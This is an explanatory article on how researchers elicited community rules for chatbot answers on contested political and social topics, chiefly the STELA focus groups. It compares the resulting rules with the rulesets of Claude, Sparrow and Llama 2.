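# What communities ask of AI answers on contested social and political topics

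## Why ask communities how a chatbot should answer contested questions?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about abortion, immigration, policing, race, gender and other topics on which large groups of people disagree. The companies that build these chatbots decide the broad outline of the answers. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also asked members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow, using focus groups, interviews, votes and structured discussions. Any procedure for getting such rules from people is called elicitation.

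Contested topics come up often in conversations with chatbots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. So if a chatbot sways anyone's politics, it probably does so through how it explains the issues.

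If a user asks why women often earn less than men in the same job, a chatbot could reply in a sentence or two that many women take time out of work to have children and so advance more slowly. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used almost exactly this answer in a sample dialogue for focus groups. The answer follows the rule that a chatbot should give the user a well-documented cause and add nothing else.

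Another chatbot could report that people disagree. Some attribute the gap to the hours and careers that women choose, others to employers who discriminate and to a division of childcare that few women freely chose. The chatbot would give each explanation about the same space and let the reader decide. This balanced answer follows a rule of impartiality, which means not favouring one group or political side over another.

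Or the chatbot could start with which groups the user is comparing, since the pay gap between all working men and all working women is usually larger than the gap between men and women with the same job, hours and experience. It would then go through several causes and the exceptions to each. This answer follows the rule of contextualisation, which means adding the background, causes and exceptions a reader needs to understand a complex issue.

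Each of these answers is defensible, but each has a drawback. The short answer gives only one cause. The balanced answer can make a weak argument look as strong as the opposing one, and a reader in a hurry may not finish the contextual answer.

Developers have settled on different rules. The primer *LLM Civic Discourse* lists "political even-handedness" as Anthropic's goal and "objectivity" as OpenAI's, and cites reporting that Google's Gemini has been far less willing than other models to discuss political figures and elections. Even-handedness, as Fortune (2025) reported it, means treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". An even-handed answer on pay could differ from one that simply follows the evidence, and a chatbot could also decline to answer.

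### Fact and value

Part of the question about pay is factual. Economists can measure how large the gap is among people who do the same job for the same hours, and how much of it appears after a first child. But measurement cannot settle whether a gap that comes from childcare is unfair, or whether employers ought to close it. Philosophers usually trace this distinction between what is and what ought to be to David Hume. A contested topic is a social or political question on which large groups disagree, usually over values and sometimes over facts. The two are hard to separate in practice, because even when every cause on a list is a matter of fact, choosing which to mention first is partly a value judgement.

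OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for its models, says of ethical questions that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It contrasts them with mathematics, where there is an objective test of success and a clever enough model can work out the right answer for itself. A better model might predict more accurately which answers people would accept, but somebody would still have to decide whose acceptance counts.

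### How a model acquires its rules

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which is called pre-training. *Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo, 2025) describes what the model picks up at this stage as an "is" normativity. The model learns that "she" goes with "is" and not "are", and in the same way it learns whatever its sources habitually wrote about women and work. Because those sources come from societies with prejudices, a pre-trained model leans in directions that nobody deliberately chose.

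Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller body of material that shows the behaviour they want. In Schwerzmann and Campolo's view, this step introduces an "ought".

The most common method relies on human feedback. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual stages. The chatbot first learns from good sample answers. It then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

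The scores rest on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 70 raters in 100 prefer the balanced answer on pay to the short one, the best-fitting scores are about 0.85 apart. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards the balanced answer for everybody, including people who agree with the other 30. If the raters split evenly, the two scores are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared either way. A single score cannot show that two groups want opposite things, which is one reason why Stanczak and colleagues regard merging divergent values into one signal as a hard problem.

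Developers can use written principles to replace much of the raters' work. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in 2023, describes a method with two phases. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers, each time against one principle from the list, such as "Choose the response that uses fewer stereotypes", and its choices replace the human ratings in reinforcement learning. A written list of rules for a chatbot's answers is a ruleset, and it is also called a constitution when developers train a model on it directly.

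These documents have since grown longer. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with a long explanation of what Anthropic wants and why. They generally favour good judgement over strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, but they concede that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Anthropic said when it published the document that Claude now uses it to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

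OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In its March essay, the company described objectivity as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents prescribe.

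### Norms, values and preferences

A value is a broad ideal, such as fairness. A norm is a more specific rule about how a chatbot should behave, which a group holds and expects the chatbot to follow. Bergman and colleagues borrow a definition from the study of social norms, in which a norm rests on people's expectations about what others do and what others think people ought to do. Norms put values into practice, but people who share a value can still disagree about the norm. For example, someone who values fairness may want a chatbot to give both sides of the pay question equal space, while someone who values it just as much may find equal space unfair to women and want the chatbot to state outright that employers discriminate.

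A preference is only what one person would pick from the options on offer. The person needs no reasons for it and need not think that anyone else should share it. A rater who clicks on the friendlier of two answers has expressed a preference, but may still firmly believe that chatbots should not flatter people.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's October revision under which the model is to consider both what a user appears to want immediately and how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If a user is writing an angry email they might later regret, for example, the model may raise that concern, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's second thoughts as a decision the user has already made. Anyone who collects public views on chatbots faces a similar choice between what people pick on the spot and what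 they would stand by as a rule.

### Who decides

Bergman and colleagues sort the ways of choosing a model's values into three: specification, inference and elicitation.

Under specification, someone, normally the developer, writes the values down in advance. Anthropic's 2023 list drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, the rules for DeepMind's earlier chatbot Sparrow, and a good deal of trial and error. The company acknowledged that the selection "reflects our own choices as designers" and hoped for wider participation later. For the 2026 version, it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and stakeholders from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI uses public comments in its revisions, but the public has no vote on the text.

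When a chatbot's values are inferred from ratings, nobody writes them down. Raters choose between answers, and a reward model is trained on the pattern in their choices. The raters decide in one sense, but they never see the rule their choices produce, and the developer hires them and tells them what to look for, such as the more helpful answer or the more harmless one. The rule is hard to dispute because it exists only as a pattern of scores.

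Elicitation means asking people directly. The STELA researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this through focus groups in four US communities, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project turned public input into a constitution. Participants supply the norms, while the organisers choose whom to invite and what to show them, and usually turn their remarks into rules. The developer then decides whether to train on the result. Elicitation moves part of the decision outside the company, and how much depends on these details. It is also easy to combine with the other methods, since a developer can give the elicited rules to human raters or use them as a constitution.

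### The case for asking

One argument is that people who have been stereotyped or given bad official advice know things about harm that a team of engineers may not. Bergman and colleagues add that language models tend to work worse for historically marginalised groups, and that technology companies often treat such users as "edge cases". Developers may also lack ordinary local knowledge. Stanczak and colleagues imagine a chatbot that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. If this argument is right, asking communities should turn up rules, or reasons for rules, that developers had missed, and researchers can check whether it does.

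There is some reason to expect such gaps. Stanczak and colleagues compare a model's training objective to what economists call an incomplete contract, an agreement that cannot cover every situation. An instruction to avoid "harmful bias" is of little use until someone has worked out what counts as harmful, and as bias, in a given setting. Bergman and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters given very general rules interpreted them differently and often disagreed. Communities can supply the missing detail, although a focus group's ruleset will also be incomplete. Gaps can also result from a document's choice of audience. Askell and colleagues wrote theirs primarily for Claude, and Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that it seems to underplay its effects on people.

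A few companies now shape how a great many people read about abortion or policing. The argument from legitimacy is that those people deserve a say in how chatbots answer, even if they propose no new rules and the answers don't improve. Schwerzmann and Campolo take this argument furthest. They argue that talk of aligning models with human values treats a political question, who may decide what behaviour is desirable, as a technical one, and so keeps it out of democratic debate. OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that it publishes its rules so that outsiders can inspect and criticise them. That is worth having, but commenting on rules gives people much less power than helping to make them.

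### The doubts

The main worry is that individuals "do not always hold the most ethical or desirable preferences", as Bergman and colleagues themselves write, and that rules drawn from the public alone could conflict with human rights or the law. A community might want a chatbot to describe a disliked minority in degrading terms, and unanimous agreement would not make that acceptable. Bergman and colleagues propose deferring to subject-matter experts in such cases. The argument from legitimacy would then cover only the rules that the experts let stand, and somebody has to pick the experts. Still, the difficulty may be smaller than it sounds for most contested topics. Basic rights rule out the degrading description, but they leave open whether an answer about pay should be short, balanced or contextual.

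Conflict between communities looks harder to deal with. One group may insist that the chatbot name discrimination as a cause of the pay gap, while another insists that it take no side, and neither demand violates anybody's rights. Bergman and colleagues suggest going back to the communities, deferring to other stakeholders, or both. They also ask whether developers should fine-tune separate models to the values of each locale. That might suit differences between countries, but it would do little for a disagreement between neighbours. Pooling everyone's ratings into one score, as in the example of the 100 raters, lets the majority decide the answer.

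Bergman and colleagues warn that participation can also be extractive when a company uses a community's time and experience to improve a product that mainly benefits the company. Paying participants only partly addresses this complaint if the company is free to ignore what they said. If Schwerzmann and Campolo are right, the larger political question is what relationship a society wants with AI. Participants who rate the appropriateness of sample answers are asked a much narrower question, which assumes that a chatbot will be answering.

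## How were focus-group comments turned into rules?

DeepMind wrote the rules for its chatbot Sparrow after consulting legal experts and specialists in the subject. The Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), said that input from other stakeholders would be critical in future. Three months later, in December 2022, Bergman and colleagues began the STELA focus groups, which ran until March 2023. They prepared sample dialogues, had people discuss them, turned the comments into 38 rules and sent the rules to experts for review.

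### Preparing the dialogues

The researchers first recruited four experts on abusive language, with backgrounds in fields such as journalism, academia and civil rights law. Each expert listed themes and examples of hateful or inflammatory speech against one of four groups in the United States: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. One theme was the insinuation that Latina/o/x people are in the country illegally.

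The researchers then gave these themes to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. In a technique called automatic red teaming, Chinchilla wrote both sides of each conversation, playing a user who tries to draw out an offensive reply and a chatbot that gives one. The researchers wanted borderline replies, so they included words such as "veiled" and "well-meaning but" in the prompts. They generated hundreds of dialogues for each theme and read them in random order until they had at least one suitable dialogue per theme, or six to ten for each session. They shortened some of these and toned down others.

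In one dialogue, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot says they are probably eligible. The user then mentions five years of work as a software engineer, and the chatbot replies that they no longer count as underprivileged. The reply contains no slur, and explaining what is wrong with it takes some thought, so a group has something to discuss.

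The focus on toxic speech limited which rules could emerge. People who read replies that might stereotype them will mostly talk about prejudice, manners and evidence. They are unlikely to bring up privacy or the long-term dangers of AI, and the finished rules cover neither. The choice of sample replies explains these gaps at least as well as Bergman and colleagues' view that developers and communities care about different things.

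The researchers concede that the rules have gaps, which they attribute to the small number of participants and the pre-selected dialogues, which they used to spare people the worst material. Each community had two sessions. To help fill the gaps, the moderator asked in the first session what the samples had missed, and the researchers worked the answers into the samples for the second.

### Discussing them

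An outside firm recruited 44 people: 12 for the women's groups, 9 for the Latina/o/x groups, 11 for the African American groups and 12 for the Southeast Asian groups. Each received $75 an hour, or $150 in total. The participants varied in age, race, gender, area and household income, but the article does not list political views among the selection criteria. The groups could show what some women or some African Americans objected to, but they weren't set up to show whether conservatives and progressives objected to different things.

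Before the session, each participant spent about half an hour on a survey. They read six to nine dialogues, rated each on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate", and gave their reasons. They then met by video for 90 minutes in groups of four to six. A professional moderator who knew about language models asked them to explain their ratings and respond to the others' comments. After discussing each dialogue, they rated it again without seeing one another's ratings.

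The researchers derived the rules from what people said. The article gives no figures for either round of ratings, so readers can't compare them to see whether discussion changed anyone's mind. Bergman and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that deliberation helps people understand their own preferences, but they don't test this directly in the article.

The moderator did not ask the groups to reach agreement, which is why the researchers say that STELA was not "fully deliberative". Someone with an unusual complaint did not have to persuade five other people before it counted. But this also means that one person's objection can become a rule, and nobody knows how many of the 44 participants would endorse it. Procedures that put rules to a vote can count each rule's supporters. Since a norm needs a group behind it, the 38 rules are better described as candidates for norms.

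Participants also judged scripted dialogues rather than their own chats. This made their comments easier to compare, since everyone in a session had read the same words, but it also made them onlookers. Someone who had really asked about the scholarship would know whether they wanted encouragement or a quick yes or no. The researchers acknowledge that STELA was not "fully participatory", because participants neither used the chatbot nor proposed rules. They suggest that later studies give participants more say in both the samples and the rules.

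### From a comment to a rule

Two of the STELA authors separately used qualitative coding, which means labelling passages to sort and compare what people said. They worked from the transcripts and their own notes, and sorted the statements into four kinds: comments on what was appropriate in a reply, comments on what was inappropriate, suggestions for a better reply, and remarks about the focus group itself. They then wrote provisional rules from the complaints and suggestions. Praise did not lead to rules, so the ruleset records what annoyed people better than what they already liked.

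One participant, for example, said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean". The researchers rewrote this as the provisional rule "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." That's a reasonable reading, but it took several decisions. They turned a complaint about one reply into a rule for all replies. They replaced "mean" with "rude", which has more to do with manners. They also added "towards the user", so the rule doesn't forbid being judgemental about other people.

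The two authors then compared their lists and agreed on common wording. They kept even the rules that only one of them had found. This made the list more complete, but a rule could be based on one researcher's reading of one remark.

After the last session, they merged similar rules from different groups. Three of the provisional rules were about assumptions:

- "Chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences" (Latina/o/x groups)
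- "Chatbot should not make too many assumptions of user or wants of user" (women's groups)
- "Chatbot should not assume the user's preferences" (Southeast Asian groups)

In the final ruleset, these became a single rule that the chatbot "should not assume any qualities about the user", such as their identity, preferences or intentions, "unless explicitly stated".

The merged rule is clearer than any of the three but stricter than the women's version, which ruled out only "too many" assumptions. If a user asks how soon after giving birth it is safe to go running, a chatbot that assumes the user has just had a baby breaks the final rule, since the question could be about a partner. The women's version would probably allow this single assumption. Perhaps the women used "too many" loosely and would have been happy with the stricter rule, but the researchers sent the merged wording to experts and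 not back to the participants.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose recording such differences in the constitution itself. When a disagreement persists, the constitution would print a minority wording beside the main one, with equal standing and a note of who proposed it and why. To qualify, the disagreement would have to survive informed discussion, be shared by a constituency rather than just individuals, and concern values rather than facts. The same body would draft both versions, since a separate body would probably write the minority one less well.

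The women's "too many" would not yet qualify, because the four communities never discussed the rule with one another. But anyone who reads only the merged rule can't tell that they had something to discuss.

### Checking the rules

Four experts in qualitative research and identity-based harm reviewed the rules. Each took the rules from one community and checked that they were clear and faithful to what participants had said. A second outside review compared the whole set with legal standards, human rights principles and good practice in online safety. Bergman and colleagues left its results out of the published ruleset because that review was not meant to defer to the participants.

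The researchers rely mainly on the first review and the separate coding by two authors to answer the worry that they wrote the rules themselves. These checks protect against misreadings, but they cannot show that participants would accept the rules. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which presents a method for generating constitutions from people's reasons and values, treats principles that stakeholders have never seen as only candidates and advises developers to check them with those stakeholders before training a model.

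The same paper also gives a reason to show people the whole document. Participants had little preference between individual principles from two constitutions, but preferred one constitution on every measure when they compared them as wholes. A reviewer who sees only one community's rules could miss a problem with the full list, such as two rules in tension. Bergman and colleagues found such tensions, for instance where avoiding harm makes an answer less helpful. They regard these as a sign of good coverage and leave the question of which rule should take priority to later work.

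They reply similarly to the objection that 44 Americans are too few. They wanted detailed reasons rather than statistical replication, and they expect that other researchers can test the themes that several communities shared. They don't claim that the list is exhaustive or that their method is the best. That is fair as long as nobody uses the number of rules on a subject to measure how much the public cares about it.

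### Letting participants do the coding

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried to reduce the researchers' influence by giving participants much of the work. They recruited 11 students at MIT and 15 professionals in India, paid them $17 an hour and asked them to imagine a chatbot that teaches history to high school students. Participants chatted with the model about any history they liked, then labelled the values they saw in its replies. Each group then discussed the labels, agreed on a final set with definitions, and ranked the values in it.

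The groups produced axes, or dimensions on which answers can differ, rather than rules. One of the MIT group's axes was how far an answer goes beyond simple facts to explain how events affected different groups. An axis gives developers something to measure, but to turn it into a rule, they would still need to decide how much of it is desirable.

A researcher interpreting the labels alone could get a lot wrong. All the MIT participants read the same short account of Thanksgiving, and their labels ranged from "factual" to "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students meant race and cultural framing. A researcher who merged these labels because the words matched would have missed that difference.

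The researchers still had some influence. Early on, participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and the researchers changed the training until the labels were more about values. Practical problems also affected the results. Only 6 people came to the MIT discussion, and the 12 who joined the Indian one online lost time to technical faults. Some Indian participants doubted that they had reached a consensus. Soni and colleagues present the study as a pilot and do not treat either list as a community's view.

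*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) describes a similar process. The participants talked to ChatGPT, reviewed the conversations and drew up a "wishlist" of chatbot behaviours, defining the terms themselves. The researchers then refined the resulting taxonomy with AI safety researchers, clinicians and young adults who had not taken part. The refinement at least involved people close to the participants, but the researchers still decided the final wording.

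### Dividing the work

Samiksha is a set of health questions for testing chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues built it in the summer of 2025, dividing the work between organisations and individual users (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026). They interviewed five Indian health organisations, which were not paid, about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Fifteen data workers, all regular chatbot users, then wrote 810 questions in their own languages for 10 rupees a question. Twenty-three people, including 12 of the question writers, rated three models' answers for 20 rupees a task.

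The researchers wrote the scoring criteria, which left out much of the organisations' advice. The organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, to sound reassuring without giving orders, and to consider the user's family and social situation. The researchers reduced this to four criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. Scoring a single reply can't test whether a chatbot asks a question and then uses the answer. The organisations also disagreed. One preferred a slightly optimistic answer, and another wanted a factually complete one with references. Broad criteria can accommodate both preferences without establishing which is better.

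To offset this, the researchers also asked raters to pick the answer they personally preferred from each pair, with no guidance on what counted as good, and to record their reasons aloud. This let raters apply standards missing from the four criteria.

Samiksha also offers some evidence that examples influence what people bring up. The researchers gave question writers sample questions to help them start, and one about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. If one example can do that, a STELA session built around six or more prepared dialogues about stereotyping probably has a strong effect on what participants think to mention.

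### Writing the rules in the room

Prepared samples can also reveal norms that people have trouble putting into words. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, held two workshops at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building a chatbot. Four senior editors attended each workshop, and three attended both. At the first, in late 2025, the editors knew that the chatbot's tone was wrong for its readers but could not say exactly what tone would be right.

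For the second workshop, in spring 2026, the researchers gave the editors 20 real exchanges from a prototype. Each editor chose three and corrected them as they would correct an article. One answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was true but left out so much that the editor correcting it thought it could reinforce prejudice. As the editors explained their changes, the group built up a list of values and rules and worked through the contradictions.

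The researchers then showed the editors four answers that they had deliberately written in the wrong style with Claude, including one full of emojis. The editors had to justify each correction with a rule on the list or change the list. They objected strongly to chattiness, figurative language and guesses about what the reader was thinking. In doing so, they stated limits they had not managed to express before. The STELA researchers therefore had good reason to start from concrete, slightly objectionable replies, even if those replies also narrowed the discussion.

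In the workshop, the editors and researchers together worked out five values and twelve rules. One rule is to avoid making assumptions about the reader, much like STELA's merged rule, though the editors reached it from a very different starting point. The developers soon replaced the conversational answers with impersonal ones that open with a summary.

Participants had more control over the wording of the rules here than in STELA, but not over what happened to the rules afterwards. The encyclopedia's management owns the project and can override the editors' rules. Management also cares more than the editors do about reaching young readers and is more willing to relax the formal style. Beltoft and colleagues recommend that any such project state openly how much power its participants have, from being consulted to being in control. Enni and colleagues do this, writing that the editors had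 influence but no power over the design. They propose making the editors formal co-owners of the project and requiring a formal editorial process before anyone can set the rules aside.

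## What rules did the focus groups ask for?

Impartiality was the most common category among the 38 rules from the STELA focus groups. Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules into ten categories, with 10 under impartiality and 9 under helpfulness. They sorted three developers' lists the same way: Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude, DeepMind's 2022 rules for Sparrow, and a list for Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023.

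Two of the authors sorted the rules into categories and resolved their disagreements through discussion. They could put a rule in more than one category, so the 38 rules produced 47 codings. The percentages below are shares of those 47 codings.

| Category | What its rules require | STELA focus groups | Claude (2023) | Sparrow (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Not taking sides or slanting answers | 10 (21.3%) | 0 | 1 (4.2%) | 0 |
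| Helpful | Useful information that addresses the question | 9 (19.1%) | 4 (4.9%) | 4 (16.7%) | 1 (6.7%) |
| Considerate | Politeness and regard for the user's feelings | 6 (12.8%) | 13 (15.9%) | 1 (4.2%) | 0 |
| Humble | Allowing for uncertainty and not presuming | 6 (12.8%) | 4 (4.9%) | 1 (4.2%) | 0 |
| Factual | Correct information | 5 (10.6%) | 2 (2.4%) | 2 (8.3%) | 1 (6.7%) |
| Harmless | No threats, harassment or harmful stereotypes | 5 (10.6%) | 25 (30.5%) | 9 (37.5%) | 11 (73.3%) |
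| Honest | No deception about what the chatbot is or can do | 5 (10.6%) | 13 (15.9%) | 5 (20.8%) | 0 |
| Formal | A professional, detached manner | 1 (2.1%) | 3 (3.7%) | 1 (4.2%) | 0 |
| Deferential | Putting humanity's interests above the chatbot's own | 0 | 9 (11.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Rights-respecting | Upholding fundamental human rights | 0 | 9 (11.0%) | 0 | 2 (13.3%) |
| All codings | | 47 | 82 | 24 | 15 |

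Harmlessness is the largest category in every developer's list, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the focus groups' codings. All three lists are now out of date, and Anthropic replaced its list in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The participants were also reacting to sample replies from a 2022 model.

### What participants objected to

Participants in the African American, Southeast Asian and Latina/o/x groups said that a chatbot should not favour or disfavour any group, or treat one culture as the norm. One Latina/o/x participant said it would seem very strange if a chatbot answered a general question about the United States by calling it the world's most powerful country and then mentioning its gun violence and "a regressive human rights stance". Everything in such an answer could be defensible, but the complaint was that chatbots bring up the bad side of some cultures more readily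 than others.

The rule based on such comments forbids prejudice against people, or preference for them, because of their racial, ethnic, cultural or religious group. A separate STELA rule covers impartiality between political positions. The chatbot should give several perspectives on social and political issues, while making clear when the facts strongly favour one side. All four communities also wanted the chatbot to keep personal opinions and beliefs out of its answers.

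Participants repeatedly complained that the sample replies had no links to sources. "This is something where you should be able to pull a statistic," one of them said of a reply that made a claim without explaining it. The resulting rules require accurate information and reliable citations. The groups also wanted replies to explain why a source deserves trust.

An accurate answer did not always satisfy participants. In a dialogue for the African American groups, a user asks why African Americans are underrepresented in tech, and the chatbot attributes this to the digital divide. When the user asks what that is, the chatbot describes a gap between people who have computers and internet access and people who don't, and adds that African Americans are less likely to have them "due to socio-economic factors". One participant called this "partly correct" but pointed out that state administrations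 "don't provide the same services to black schools".

The chatbot had presented unequal access as a circumstance, and the participant wanted it to mention what governments had done. Several STELA rules call for this kind of context, including one to "note when a social and political issue is nuanced". But people disagree about which context to include. A different user might have said that the answer should mention family income, or how school districts spend their money. A developer can learn from the participant's comment that the answer was too thin, but not how to choose what to add.

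The women's groups raised a similar objection to the dialogue about the pay gap. In it, the chatbot says that women often take time out to have children, and the user asks why that should be a woman's responsibility. The chatbot replies that the responsibility is shared but that women need time off after giving birth. Participants accepted that the answer might be accurate overall, but objected that it left out women who cannot have children or choose not to.

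In the scholarship dialogue, the chatbot decides that a software engineer no longer qualifies. One participant thought it should have said that it could not "make a determination" and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried about the effect on the applicant: "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat". Cost can determine whether someone continues their studies at all, so a confident wrong answer could stop them from applying.

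Nearly all the communities also objected to a definitive tone on complex social or political questions. They wanted the chatbot to leave room for uncertainty and not to guess the user's identity, preferences or intentions.

Sparrow's rules already forbid medical, legal and financial advice. The Southeast Asian and women's groups were also worried about advice on financial aid and careers, where good advice depends on knowing someone's circumstances. For example, a chatbot can discourage someone from applying for a PhD without giving medical, legal or investment advice. The groups were especially concerned about members of minorities, because poor advice can harm them more.

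Participants did not want the chatbot to refuse, though. One STELA rule calls for "specific and practical guidance" when a user asks for help with a problem. They also wanted the chatbot to be polite, and another rule forbids it to "dismiss or minimise the user's feelings or experience". Several participants added that it should never be less truthful in order to be considerate.

### What the four communities shared

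All four communities produced rules on accuracy and citations, on harmful stereotypes, on personal opinions, on assumptions about the user, and on prejudice for or against groups. Bergman and colleagues also give the number of codings for each community:

| Category | African American | Southeast Asian | Latina/o/x | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Helpful | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
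| Considerate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Humble | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Factual | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Formal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All codings | 27 | 30 | 21 | 21 |

These add up to 99, about twice the 47 codings for the whole ruleset, presumably because a rule that several communities raised counts once for each. If so, the overall table shows how many distinct rules there are of each kind, and the community table gives some idea of how widely the communities shared them.

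Impartiality has the most distinct rules, but helpfulness comes up more often across the communities, with 20 codings to impartiality's 18. Factual rules are the most widely shared of the larger categories. The 5 factual rules account for 14 codings, so on average nearly three of the four communities asked for each one, compared with just under two for each impartiality rule. Someone looking for norms that hold across these communities might reasonably start with accuracy and citations.

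The differences between communities rest on very small numbers of rules. Bergman and colleagues write that the Latina/o/x groups prioritised impartiality, but those groups produced five rules on impartiality and five on helpfulness. The paper also singles out the African American groups for helpfulness and humility. They had the most rules on humility, by one, but the Southeast Asian groups had more on helpfulness. The women's emphasis on consideration rests on four rules, compared with three in each of two other communities. One more comment, or a different decision about merging two rules, could change any of these rankings.

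The communities also discussed different dialogues. The Southeast Asian groups read about a student who gets poor advice on a scholarship, and they produced the most rules about being helpful. The dialogue alone could explain this result, though these groups may care more about helpfulness.

The same doubt applies to some of the rules that only one community raised. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, but the organisers had already raised the subject by making immigration status one of the themes of the sample dialogues. African American participants did not want the chatbot to infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants wanted no denigrating language about a group's culture or customs. Such specific rules are useful because a rater can check an answer for "illegal aliens" much more easily than for bias.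 Nobody asked the other communities about these rules, so it is unclear whether they would reject them.

### Neither validated nor contested

Bergman and colleagues conclude that participants wanted reasonable, helpful answers that took account of how complicated the issues are, and were "by and large" not looking to have their beliefs "validated or contested". On this account, a woman who thinks her employer underpays women doesn't want a chatbot to cheer her on or argue her out of her belief.

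The conclusion rests on how the researchers interpreted what participants said. They did not ask participants to choose between an answer that agreed with them and one that didn't. The survey asked whether a reply was appropriate, not whether it matched the participant's own views, and participants were judging how a chatbot had treated somebody else. "By and large" implies exceptions, but the article gives no count of them. People in a moderated discussion may also be reluctant to say that they like being agreed with. Later experiments, in which people choose between answers, test the claim more directly.

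Some of the comments are hard to classify. The participant who brought up services to Black schools wanted the chatbot to state something the participant already believed. This was a request for an answer closer to the participant's own view and, if the statement is true and relevant, also for a missing fact. We can't tell from the comment which of these motivated the participant. The rule about not minimising a user's experience raises a similar difficulty. If someone writes that they lost a promotion because of their race, the experience they describe includes a belief about its cause, so a chatbot that takes the experience seriously partly accepts the belief.

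Bergman and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain what they heard. Women and people of colour in the United States often find that others ignore their accounts of their own lives or doubt their knowledge, so they may be especially keen that chatbots not do the same. The researchers liken the participants' priorities to an ethics of care, a tradition in moral philosophy that emphasises attention to the needs of particular people. If they are right, participants wanted a chatbot to take them seriously, which it can do without agreeing with them. People with a different history might then care less about this, so the finding may not carry over to the general public.

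### How different were the developers' rules?

The gap on impartiality (21.3% for the focus groups, 0% for Claude) partly reflects how the researchers defined their categories. They define an impartial rule as one that tells the chatbot to be neutral and not take sides. Their example is the STELA rule against prejudice towards racial, ethnic, cultural or religious groups. They define a rights-respecting rule as one that upholds fundamental rights, and the first right they mention is freedom from discrimination. The STELA rule fits that definition at least as well, yet they count no STELA rule as rights-respecting. They also list freedom from discrimination among the concerns that appear only in developers' lists, which is odd because the focus groups spent much of their time on prejudice.

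Claude's list contains close equivalents of the STELA rule. One principle favours the response that is "least racist and sexist" and least discriminatory on grounds such as religion, political opinion and national origin. Another refers to fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and a third to equal treatment. Anthropic drew all three from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Bergman and colleagues most likely coded them as rights-respecting. They counted nine principles in that category, which would match the eight from the Declaration plus the one about private information that they gave as an example. They could also have coded the three as impartial, because they allowed a rule more than one category.

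The coding does not seem entirely consistent. Bergman and colleagues counted one of Sparrow's 23 rules as impartial, but none of them requires balance between political views. The most likely candidates are the rules on stereotypes, on microaggressions (remarks that convey bias in subtle ways) and on expressing opinions. Anthropic adapted all three for Claude in nearly the same words, yet the researchers counted none of Claude's rules as impartial.

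If Claude's three principles on discrimination counted as impartial, the impartial share of Claude's list would rise from zero to 3 codings in 82, or 3.7%. Adding its principles on stereotypes, opinions and social bias would bring the share to 6 in 82, or 7.3%. These changes would close between a sixth and a third of the gap with the focus groups. Moving STELA's rules on group prejudice out of the impartial category would narrow the gap further, by about two percentage points per rule. Seven of the ten would have to be moved before the focus groups' share fell below 7.3%.

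So the part of the gap that concerns political balance is probably real. Claude's 2023 list has no principle about presenting more than one side of an issue. When Anthropic compared the list with one it had based on a public vote, it also found no close match for a public principle favouring "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

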